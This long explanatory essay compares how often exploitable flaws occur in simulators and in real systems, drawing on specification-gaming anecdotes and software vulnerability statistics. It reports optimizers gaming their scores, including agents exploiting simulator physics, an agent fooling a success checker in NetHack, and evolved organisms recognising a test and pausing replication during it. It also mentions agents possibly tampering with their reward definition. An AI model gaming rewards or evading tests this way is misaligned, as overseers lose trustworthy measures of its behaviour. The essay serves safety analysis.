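# How common exploitable flaws are in real-world systems compared with simulators

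## The question and three ways to measure flaw density

Researchers often train AI agents in simulators, programs that imitate a physical world or run a game and keep score. The agent tries different actions, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. Sometimes the agent raises its score by exploiting a mistake in the program. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Such a *simulator bug* is a difference between how a simulator behaves and how its designers assumed it would, which an optimizer (any process that searches for high-scoring behaviour) can exploit to raise the score.

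Krakovna and colleagues argue that examples like the sliding robot are relevant outside simulators, and they answer the objection that the real world has no simulator bugs for an agent to exploit. In their view, the bug is incidental and the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction", meaning that the designer's picture of the environment was wrong somewhere and the agent's behaviour took advantage of the error. In their hypothetical example, someone who builds a system to optimise road traffic may assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security vulnerabilities, and a sufficiently clever agent could discover that it does. The designer probably never thought about this assumption, and the more complex the task, the more such gaps there will be.

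This answers the objection as stated, since it shows that real systems can have the same kind of exploitable flaw as simulators, but it doesn't show how many they have. A simulator and a city's traffic network might both rest on false assumptions, but the simulator might have dozens that an agent will hit by acting at random, while the network has a handful that a paid team watches. How relevant the sliding robot is to a capable agent in the real world depends on that difference, which is an empirical question.

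Rudner and Toner (2021) make a milder form of the objection in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers. They accept that specification problems carry over to real deployments, but say that the simplest ones, such as a simulated robot exploiting a bug, usually become obvious well before deployment. They worry more about subtle misspecification that shows up only over a long time or at large scale. Their claim is about which flaws remain after inspection. It seems right for the robot, since anyone who watches the video can see that it is not walking, but it is less reassuring about flaws whose exploitation looks like ordinary success.

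In one respect, the real world is more exposed than a simulator. An agent in a sandboxed simulator cannot affect the definition of its task. In the real world, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, that definition exists physically, as a reward function stored on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and an agent may be able to affect either.

### Where a flaw can lie

The objector is right about physics. A simulator can go wrong because its code approximates the laws its designers had in mind and may depart from them. Nature has no such code. A physicist can hold a false theory and an engineer can misjudge the friction in a joint, but those errors are in the theory or the machine and don't change how gravity works.

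So real-world loopholes are in the systems people have built, rather than in the laws of physics. A program may mishandle an input that its programmers never tried. A satellite receiver may accept a false signal as real, and a help desk may follow its procedure exactly and still reset a password for the wrong caller. Two countries' tax rules can each make sense but together leave a profit untaxed. A market price may not yet reflect recent news. Code, sensors, procedures, rules and prices all reflect someone's assumptions about how others will behave.

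An *exploitable flaw*, in a real-world system or a simulator, is a property that lets someone get a result the designers or owners meant to prevent, or did not foresee and would reject. The security writer Bruce Schneier uses a similar idea in *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), where a "hack" is something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. He also shows that an ordinary mistake may not be exploitable. A typo in the 2017 US tax law classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more, but nobody could use the typo to lower their own taxes.

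In software, an exploitable flaw that breaks a security policy is usually called a *vulnerability*. Many vulnerabilities, but not all, receive a public identifier under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, stresses that the security policy may be implicit and differs between owners. In his example, a server that translates internet names into addresses answers queries from strangers. This is a vulnerability if the owner meant the server for one office, but not if the owner runs it as a public service.

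This makes every count of flaws somewhat subjective, because someone must first decide whose intentions matter. That is normally easy for a simulator, since its designers can say what they meant. It is harder for a tax code because, as Schneier notes, lobbyists get provisions inserted for their clients, sometimes without the sponsoring legislator's knowledge.

### Density, yield and reach

"The real world has far fewer bugs than a simulator" and "a capable agent would find one anyway" can both be true, even though they sound contradictory, because they rely on different measures. People often support either claim with reports that use a third measure, the number of bugs a tool found in a given number of days.

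*Flaw density* is the number of exploitable flaws relative to the size of a system. Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray, in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems*, gave the software version a formal definition in 2005:

$$V_D = \frac{V}{S}$$

Vulnerability density is V/S, where V is the number of vulnerabilities in a program and S is its size, usually in thousands of lines of source code. Because nobody knows V, the density is split into a known part, computed from the vulnerabilities found so far, and a residual part for those not yet found. The residual part adds to the risk of future exploitation.

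Alhazmi and colleagues report low densities of known vulnerabilities for Windows as of January 2005. Windows 98 had 66 in 18 million lines of code, or 0.0037 per thousand lines. Windows NT 4.0, a server system, had 179 in 16 million lines, or 0.0112 per thousand, about three times the density. They suggest that more of the NT code dealt with access from outside and that people had probably tested it harder. Testing effort is not a property of the program itself, but it affects any density based on known flaws.

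Flaw density also depends on which flaws are counted. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* (2016) reports 0.07 vulnerabilities per thousand lines for Tomcat, a widely used web server. That figure covers the 11 vulnerabilities rated important or moderate; counting all 24 published ones would more than double it. In the same study, density seems to depend strongly on a system's size or type, and smaller systems appeared to have more flaws per line. Comparisons are therefore safest between similar programs and for a single kind of flaw. For example, Google (2025) reports that the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities (errors in how a program handles its own memory) is 1,000 times lower in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code.

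*Search yield* is the number of valid flaws found per unit of effort, such as a run, a dollar or a contract examined. The standard automated search in software is fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs and watches for failures. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares fuzzing to sampling insects in a rainforest, where a few species turn up constantly and most are rare. He distinguishes the number of "species" of behaviour in a fuzzer's search space from the number it discovers per test input, and the latter is a search yield. He also stresses that a fuzzer can run for a year and find nothing without showing that the program has no flaws.

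The same code can give very different yields depending on how testing effort is allocated. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated five strategies for deciding how much extra fuzzing to do after a risky change to a program. The best strategy took 91.60 fuzzing sessions per vulnerability found, while another took 179.97 on the same projects with the same flaws.

Yield also changes as a search goes on. In the mathematical model of *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), the rate of discovery falls over time along a power law, quickly at first and then with a long tail, because the easy flaws are found first. One parameter sets the initial rate, and another sets how much harder each flaw is to find than the one before. A faster searcher starts at a higher rate, while for a more inventive one the difficulty rises more slowly. In the model, fuzzers that alter inputs blindly stop finding anything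 after a few months, but the three other kinds of searcher are still finding vulnerabilities ten years later. If the model is right, someone with only a blind fuzzer could wrongly conclude that a program has no flaws left.

The remaining measure is the chance that a system contains at least one *reachable flaw*, meaning one that a particular agent can find and use with the access, time and money it has. Much of a large program is out of an outsider's reach, and security researchers call the rest the attack surface. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) estimates the attack surface from crash records, on the reasoning that if a user's activity caused a crash, users can reach the code that was running at the time.

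An invented example shows how the three measures differ. Suppose a bank runs 50 million lines of code with 100 exploitable flaws, or 0.002 per thousand lines. A walking simulator has 5,000 lines and 10 flaws, or 2 per thousand lines, which is a thousand times the bank's density. Of the bank's flaws, 97 are in programs that only staff can open, and 3 are in the public login page, where an agent with an internet connection can reach them. The simulator's 10 flaws appear only when two bodies collide, so an agent that trains there alone can't reach any of them.

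If the agent had a stolen staff password, it could reach some of the other 97 flaws, even though the bank's code hasn't changed. With the original access, the yield still depends on how a tester searches. One tester might send random text to the login page for 400 hours and find nothing, while another reads the page's code and finds a flaw in 40 hours. The density is 0.002 flaws per thousand lines in both cases.

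Flaws in real simulators seldom go unexploited, because an agent in training can make an enormous number of attempts. The example shows only that a low flaw density doesn't guarantee security, and that larger systems are at a disadvantage. An intruder may need only one flaw, and at equal density a system a thousand times larger has a thousand times as many.

Not every flaw is dangerous. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) presents a 622-line program that creates a module with five new vulnerabilities every time it runs, so that there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities after k runs, without limit. An attacker would gain nothing by breaking into it. The paper also collects estimates of the share of published vulnerabilities that attackers ever use, which range from 2.6% to about 6%. The share they could use is larger, because attackers also pass over usable flaws that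 lead to nothing they want.

### Defenders, and four questions to ask of a system

All three measures change over time because real systems have defenders. A *defender* is a person, team or automated system that looks for flaws, repairs them, or detects and stops their use. Finding and repairing flaws lowers the density. Repair has two stages, writing a correction and installing it, because of what Spring describes as the distinction between a vulnerability in a product and its instances. A flaw in a word processor is a single vulnerability in the product, but every installed copy has its own instance. The maker can write a correction in a day, while millions of copies still have the flaw until their owners install it.

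Detection can stop an exploit partway without fixing the flaw, as when a bank freezes a suspicious transfer. Punishment also leaves the flaw in place, but it reduces attempts to exploit it. Schneier lists concern for reputation, fear of punishment and lack of time among the limits on human hackers, and he expects AI systems to lack them. He may be right, but part of punishment's effect doesn't depend on fear, because an operator who notices an attempt can prevent another by cutting off the agent's access.

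Defenders can also search for flaws with the same tools as everyone else. In another Belfer Center piece, Schneier imagines companies using AI to clean their code before release and legislatures testing new tax laws for loopholes. He adds that old code will be difficult or impossible to patch, and that a legislature may choose not to close a loophole it learns of.

How a given system compares with a simulator therefore comes down to four questions.

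1. How many exploitable flaws does it have, and per what unit? Lines of code, pages of law and deployed contracts are not interchangeable, so a density in one field rarely transfers to another.
2. What does it cost to find one? The answer belongs to a searcher as much as to a system, and it can drop sharply when a better searcher comes along, with no change in the system at all.
3. How fast do defenders close a flaw once somebody knows about it? The clock has to run until the repair reaches the systems that people actually use.
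4. What does a failed attempt cost? In a simulator the answer is close to nothing, because the program resets and the agent tries again.

The last question is how physical and digital systems differ within the real world. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, observes that experiments on physical robots are expensive because they break the robots, and that feedback from moving bodies arrives far more slowly than feedback from electronics. He thinks the gap between simulation and reality prevents some of the worst exploitation. He expects no such protection for agents that handle email, bank accounts or video recommendations. These agents learn in the same digital environment in which they act, feedback takes about as long as a server's delay, and he expects exploitative behaviour.

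## Simulators and evolved hardware

Many of the best-known simulator exploits come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 32 stories from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score a population of candidate designs using a rule called the *fitness function*, copy the high scorers with small random changes, and repeat.

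One of the oldest examples is from 1994, when the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. He scored land creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or a snake-like crawl. Instead he got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some somersaulting to keep their momentum. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

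The simulated physics was correct in this case. A real tower would also fall over, so the flaw was in the score, and scoring a real robot this way would cause the same problem. Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being tall instead of jumping. He then scored how high the lowest block rose, and some creatures grew a long pole with a heavy head, tipped over, and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

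### Free energy from twitching

Sims wanted creatures that swam fast, and some reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts, which exploited an error in the simulator's physics. Lehman and colleagues explain that the simulator used Euler's method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when a creature moved quickly.

A simulator can't follow motion continuously. It calculates positions and speeds at intervals of length $h$, the step size, and Euler's method assumes that speed and force stay constant during each step. Suppose a body part swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, with position $x$, speed $v$ and angular frequency $\omega$ (the number of swings per second times $2\pi$). The method gives

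$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n$$

The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, which stays constant for a real frictionless spring. When we substitute the two update rules into this formula, the terms containing $xv$ cancel, leaving

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E_n$$

The factor is always greater than 1, so every step adds energy. When the part moves outward, the spring's pull grows during the step, but the method uses the weaker pull from the start of the step, so it slows the part too little. When the part moves back in, the method uses a pull that is too strong and speeds the part up too much.

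The gain depends heavily on frequency. With an illustrative step size of a hundredth of a second, one second of simulated time takes 100 steps:

| Swings per second | $\omega h$ | Energy factor per step | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.01 | 1.0001 | 1.01 times the start |
| 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 2.7 times |
| 4.8 | 0.3 | 1.09 | about 5,500 times |

In water, drag removes energy. If the drag on the part, per unit of mass, is $c$ times its speed, the energy is multiplied by about $1 - ch + \omega^2h^2$ per step, averaged over a swing, so the part gains energy only if $\omega^2 h$ is greater than $c$. Slow strokes lose energy, as they would in real water, and fast ones gain it. A designer who tested the simulator with an ordinary paddling stroke would have seen nothing wrong.

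The factor doesn't depend on how far the part swings, so a small movement gains energy in the same proportion as a large one. Small parts are also easier to move quickly. In Sims's simulator, muscle strength grew with a part's cross-section and mass grew with its volume, so small parts had more force for their weight. A swimmer is more complicated than a weight on a spring, but the same error would favour fast, small movements.

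Sims's finished simulator used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step size. He also fixed a collision bug that threw creatures into the air when they knocked two corners of their own bodies together. After these fixes, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws of physics. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a video of outtakes showing some of the earlier "unexpected methods of cheating".

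A later simulator for soft robots saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between steps. The program pushed them back out, and these pushes let them vibrate across the floor. The researchers had to set a minimum body size, add damping at the ground and change the step calculation.

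### Hide-and-seek and Q*bert

Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. At each moment after a preparation period, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. Both teams could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place.

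In early versions the playing field had no edge. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues. The OpenAI researchers closed this loophole by adding walls around the field and a 10-point penalty for going too far outside it.

After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the field. The researchers thought this would be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, seekers began to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent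 that gripped the box beneath it carried the box along.

The hiders responded to box surfing by learning to lock every box before the seekers could move. This defence was only partial, and it left the flaw in the simulator. The hiders' reward kept falling, which Baker and colleagues attributed to small teams not having enough time to lock all the boxes. The hiders also exploited the simulator themselves by pushing ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall and out of the game.

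Unlike these examples, Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms, was a commercial product that people had played for decades. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolutionary algorithm to train agents on eight Atari games, with the game's score as the reward. In one Q*bert solution, the agent repeatedly jumped off a platform to lure an enemy to its death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points for a new one. Lehman and colleagues describe it as a known bug in which the game fails to count the lost life. If the first account is right, the flaw may have been in the balance of the rules rather than in the code.

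In the other solution, the agent completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random, while the platforms blinked and the game didn't move on to the next level. Its score rose to nearly a million, compared with a previous best of around 24,000, and stopped rising only because the researchers had limited the length of a game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know why this happens, and the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, hadn't known about the bug either. The trick was unreliable, since the same trained network scored low in 22 of 30 test games. The researchers report no fix for the bug, which can't be patched on a 1980s cartridge.

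### Why the search yield is high

Simulators can run trials very quickly. One version of the hide-and-seek training got through 132.3 million games in 34 hours, or more than 1,000 games per second. At that rate, the 380 million games before box surfing appeared would take about four days, so the exploit could be found quickly even though it took many attempts.

Failure is cheap as well. Hide-and-seek agents could lose points, but no number of lost points would have ended the search.

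Usually nobody has tried to break a simulator before training starts, so the training run is the first test for exploitable flaws. Designers check the behaviour they expect, and Dharna and colleagues point out that designers often leave constraints unwritten because a human player would respect them anyway. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cables that bring aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

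Some flaws can also be exploited by degrees. Once a swimmer twitches fast enough to overcome the drag, twitching slightly faster raises its score slightly, so a search that makes small random changes can reach the exploit gradually. The million-point bug in Q*bert seems to offer no such gradual improvement, because it depends on completing the level in a particular way. This may be one reason people missed it for so long.

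The number of flaws found also depends on the algorithm doing the searching. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, one research task is to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, researchers gave an agent extra rewards based on a language model's assessment of its progress, and the agent was scored as successful 40% of the time. It had stayed on the first level, eaten a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, and waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which the program checking for success counted as reaching the real one. Earlier algorithms had trained on the same task without finding this flaw.

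Simulators that are neural networks may be the easiest to exploit. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to predict what happens in the video game Doom, then trained an agent using only its predictions. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs. Because the network had learned from a limited sample of play, its predictions could be wrong anywhere outside that sample.

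### Simulators have defenders too

Simulators, like real systems, have people who repair them. Sims, the soft-robot researchers and the OpenAI team all fixed at least some of the flaws that their creatures or agents had exploited. Researchers are in some ways better placed to do this than most defenders of real software, because they own the code, can stop a run whenever they like, and have no customers who must install an update.

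Their weakness is that they generally act after the exploit has succeeded. Jakob Foerster, who helped to build a set of training tasks based on the game StarCraft II, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going to plan until the team watched the agents play. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and won the battles. The team changed the boundary to prevent this. The late discovery wasted only some computing time, whereas a bank that checked its footage only after a theft would lose money.

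Sometimes one repair isn't enough. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's fixed inputs and stop replicating during it. When he varied the inputs, organisms evolved that did the useful tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally solved the problem by comparing each organism's replication rate with its ancestors'. Some physicists worked with William Punch to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point. After they patched their model, the next search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

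Still, several of these projects got the behaviour they wanted after a few repairs, which suggests that a given search could often reach only a few flaws in a given simulator, perhaps fewer than ten. This estimate is rough and probably low, because researchers stop looking once the behaviour seems right, and a better search might find more, as it did in NetHack. But if the estimate is close, simulators are easy to exploit even without a huge number of bugs, mainly because the search takes so little effort and continues until it succeeds.

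### Evolution on physical hardware

Some researchers have run evolutionary algorithms on real electronics instead of in simulators. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a chip with reconfigurable connections and scored them on whether they could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did this perfectly, without the clock or timing components that an engineer would use. Lehman and colleagues report that it worked only at the temperature of the lab and relied on quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because the parts affected each other electromagnetically.

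Thompson got the result he asked for, so this is hardly an exploit. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a closer case, an accidental radio. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. He gave the algorithm ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, but no capacitors, which normally provide the timing. Preliminary tests rewarded only oscillation, and because random circuits almost never oscillate, the algorithm had nothing to improve. He therefore also rewarded stronger output, even if it was just noise.

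Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. These circuits were picking up radio waves from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. They scored well because the signal was steady enough during the 2 milliseconds in which Layzell measured it.

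Even the successful oscillators depended on things nobody had planned. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because current was flowing through it. When Layzell simulated the evolved circuits with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real ones, the simulated versions didn't oscillate.

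The experimenters misjudged what could affect the circuit. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation always limits these influences to the ones somebody has written into the program. A real lab contains radio waves, heat and mains interference whether or not anyone has thought of them. In that sense, an optimizer has more unintended ways to reach its goal in the physical world than in a simulator.

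Such routes are less useful than they sound, though. A bug in a physics engine works in every copy of the engine, but the radio would have lost its signal if someone had switched off the computers. The radio also scored highly only because Layzell had rewarded noise. An unmodelled physical channel becomes an exploitable flaw when the measure of success responds to it, so the number of such channels is, on its own, a poor guide to how common exploitable flaws are.

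Layzell's trials were also unusually fast for physical hardware. Setting up a circuit took less than 1 millisecond, settling took 5 milliseconds and measuring took 2, so the board could in principle test more than 100 circuits per second without wearing anything out. These experiments therefore show what a search can find in physical hardware when trials are fast and cause no wear, which is unusual outside a lab.

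### What the anecdotes leave out

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers whose simulators behaved as intended had nothing to submit. For a sequel, Dharna and colleagues chose 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented. The sequel shows that exploits still occur with newer methods and in newer environments. Neither collection can show how often they occur, because both selected surprising cases and nobody counted the uneventful runs.

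These collections are also biased in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues say most such results are never published, because researchers see them as obstacles, fix the bug and carry on. The true number of simulator exploits must therefore be far larger than the collections suggest. The share of simulators, or of training runs, that contain one is unknown.

Two of the original studies report how many runs they included, though the numbers are small. Layzell's 20 runs produced ten genuine oscillators, so at least half ended in the intended behaviour. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on eight games, three times each, and report bugs in only one game, Q*bert. Judging by the final scores, just one of the three Q*bert runs found the million-point bug. Neither study was designed to measure how common flaws are, and the other seven games may have bugs that the agents didn't find in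 ten hours of training on 400 processors.

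## Estimating how many undiscovered vulnerabilities software contains

Records of flaws are much better for software than for simulators. Vendors and public databases log vulnerabilities individually, often with dates and the finders' names. But they log only the flaws that somebody has found and reported. An attacker looking for a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about, is interested in the unreported flaws. Security researchers have argued for years about how many of these there are.

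### Sparse or dense

The debate is usually over whether vulnerabilities are "sparse" or "dense". The security researcher Dan Geer thought they were sparse. He proposed that the US government buy up the vulnerabilities on the world market and publish them so that vendors could fix them, and Spring quotes him as believing that they are "scarce enough" for this to work. If Geer is right, every flaw a defender buys leaves attackers noticeably worse off, and a large enough budget could nearly exhaust the supply. Spring also quotes Schneier, who thinks vulnerabilities are plentiful but unevenly distributed. On that view, defenders shouldn't expect to find them all, but they can make software much more secure with practices that remove the ones that are easy to find.

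Robert Graham, writing at Errata Security, says that vulnerabilities are sparse but code is dense. Researchers have studied a few critical programs, such as the Chrome browser and the encryption library OpenSSL, so thoroughly that fixing another flaw in them makes a real difference. But the world's software is so large, and changes so fast, that new flaws appear faster than people remove old ones. A defender who agrees with Graham would concentrate on the critical programs, since auditing a random internet-connected gadget barely affects the total number of flaws.

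Graham's evidence is mostly about prices. He writes that a hacker could earn $1 million for an iPhone vulnerability, whereas 15 years earlier the US National Security Agency (NSA) didn't pay for Windows vulnerabilities because they were so easy to get. This suggests that vulnerabilities have become much harder to find, although prices also depend on demand, and an iPhone now holds more information that a spy would want.

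According to a reader who replied to Graham, an Air Force experiment scanned three million lines of proprietary code and found one "critical vulnerability" per 70 lines. That is about 14 per thousand lines, more than a thousand times the known density in Windows NT 4.0. Scanning tools tend to flag a lot of harmless code, so much of the difference probably comes from what each count includes.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether all this searching helps. Publishing a flaw lets the vendor distribute a fix, but it also tells attackers about the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. In his model, publication reduces the expected damage only if

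$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability that an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw. $C_{pub}$ is the damage from attacks after publication, and $C_{priv}$ is the extra damage an attacker would do in secret if they found the flaw first. If $C_{pub}$ is 100 and $C_{priv}$ is 20, publication is worthwhile only if $p_r$ is above 83%. When software has a huge number of flaws, two people rarely find the same one, so $p_r$ is small and publication does more harm than good.

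Rescorla therefore looked for signs that undiscovered flaws were running out. A fixed release of a program has a fixed set of flaws, so discoveries should slow down as researchers find them. He found no clear slowdown in the four releases he examined: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all 1,391 flaws, which biased the result towards finding a decline, gave a half-life of roughly three years (the paper gives both 2.5 and 3.5). He couldn't rule out that there was no depletion at all, which would make the supply of flaws effectively infinite. He suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to patching and recovery.

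Rescorla's data are too noisy to support the stronger reading. At the usual 95% margin of error, the Windows NT figures also fit a discovery rate that fell by more than half. He also had no separate measure of how hard people were searching, and a growing number of searchers can keep discoveries steady while the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities shrinks. He acknowledged that automatic patching would lower $C_{pub}$ and strengthen the case for disclosure. Automatic updates have since become common, so his conclusion is probably weaker now, though many systems still go unpatched for a long time.

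### Estimating the total from overlap

It is possible to estimate how many flaws a program has without finding them all. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For software, suppose two teams independently search the same program. The first finds $n_1$ flaws, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ flaws are on both lists. If all flaws are equally easy to find, the first team should have found about the same share of the second team's list as of the total, $N$:

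$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If the first team finds 100 flaws, the second finds 80, and 10 are on both lists, then the first team found an eighth of the second team's flaws. Its 100 flaws should also be about an eighth of all the flaws, which makes the total 800. Together the teams have found 170 different flaws, so about 630 remain. The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is small. With 7 shared flaws instead of 10, the estimated total would be 1,143, and with 13 it would be 615.

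A bigger problem is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, which each team has a 50% chance of finding, and 5,000 hard ones, which each team has a 1% chance of finding. Each team finds about 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. Their lists share about 25 easy flaws and probably at most one hard one. The formula gives a total of about 400, when the true total is 5,100. The estimate is too low because both teams find many of the same easy flaws, which makes it look as though they have covered more of the program than they have.

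The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the program between them, they will find few of the same flaws, even if the program contains few. Spring rejects the method for fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the two searches aren't statistically independent. These are good reasons not to trust an exact figure. But when two searchers use similar tools and we can match their findings reliably, the estimate is probably too low, so it can still serve as a rough lower limit.

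### How often two people find the same flaw

A *rediscovery rate* is the share of known flaws that a second party finds independently within a stated period. The two best-known studies were published in 2017, and the rates they report differ by a factor of two to four.

In the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) checked how many of the vulnerabilities in a research group's private collection had later become public. The collection contained 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability), which the group, active in the markets for such tools, had developed between 2002 and 2016, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Earlier studies had relied on manufactured data or on flaws submitted to bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports (The Intercept, 2017).

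After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile. CyberScoop's *Zero-day study* also gives figures of 0.87% after 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the initial discovery, but about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Ablon told CyberScoop that the study could detect only public discoveries. A foreign intelligence service might have secretly held some of the same flaws.

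If every exploit had the same constant chance of ending each year, an average life of 6.9 years would imply that about 13% end each year, rather than 5.7%. The 6.9 years comes from a statistical model of 127 exploits, while the 5.7% describes overlap in a stockpile, so neither figure can be substituted for the other.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used developers' bug records instead. They looked for vulnerabilities that at least two parties had reported, counting a company's own security team as a party. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones.

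| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | With a second finder | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures are from the final version. Herr and colleagues first reported that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities were rediscovered within a year. They lowered the rates after finding that some of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeated reports from the same person or from Google's automated testing system. The OpenSSL rate is probably too low, because the project kept poor records of duplicates. Two teams found its Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only one team.

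Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the studies to differences in their questions and data. RAND asked how often the public found a flaw that a private group had kept for use. Such a group has good reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues counted any case where two parties reported the same flaw to a developer, even if they used the same tools or followed each other's work. Their records could also reveal duplicates before a flaw became public, which RAND's comparison could not.

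Other features of the second study lower its rates. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so the records mostly cover rediscoveries made before then. Less serious flaws also seem easier to rediscover. At the bounty company Bugcrowd, 16.9% of the most serious flaws had a second finder, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels.

The estimated total depends heavily on which rediscovery rate is used, because the overlap formula is equivalent to dividing $n_2$ by that rate, $m/n_1$. If other people find 100 flaws in a program during the year, a rate of 5.7% implies a total of about 1,750, and a rate of 21.9% implies about 460. The estimate of 1,750 may be too high, because flaws in a private stockpile are probably harder to find than those the public is finding. Public researchers tend to look in the same places with the same tools, so the estimate of 460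 may be too low.

### Does computing theory settle the question?

Spring argues that such an estimate is unnecessary because the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited. He starts from the *halting problem*, for which Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. *Rice's theorem* extends this result to every property of what programs do that some programs have and others don't.

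Spring imagines a general checker that labels each state of any program as secure or vulnerable. To label them all, it would have to determine whether the list of states ever ends, and therefore whether the program stops. Turing showed that no program can determine this in every case, so the checker can't exist.

Spring argues that nobody could check every state of a real program, even though computers have limited memory. A program with a network connection can read and write indefinitely, so it effectively has unlimited memory. Even an isolated program using 3.5 gigabytes has about $10^{8.4\text{ billion}}$ possible states. If an analyst summarised each kilobyte in a single logical statement, there would still be more than $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ combinations, and cryptographers consider $10^{77}$ too many to search. Spring concludes that defenders should always expect another vulnerability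 and focus on distributing patches quickly and building systems that keep working after something goes wrong.

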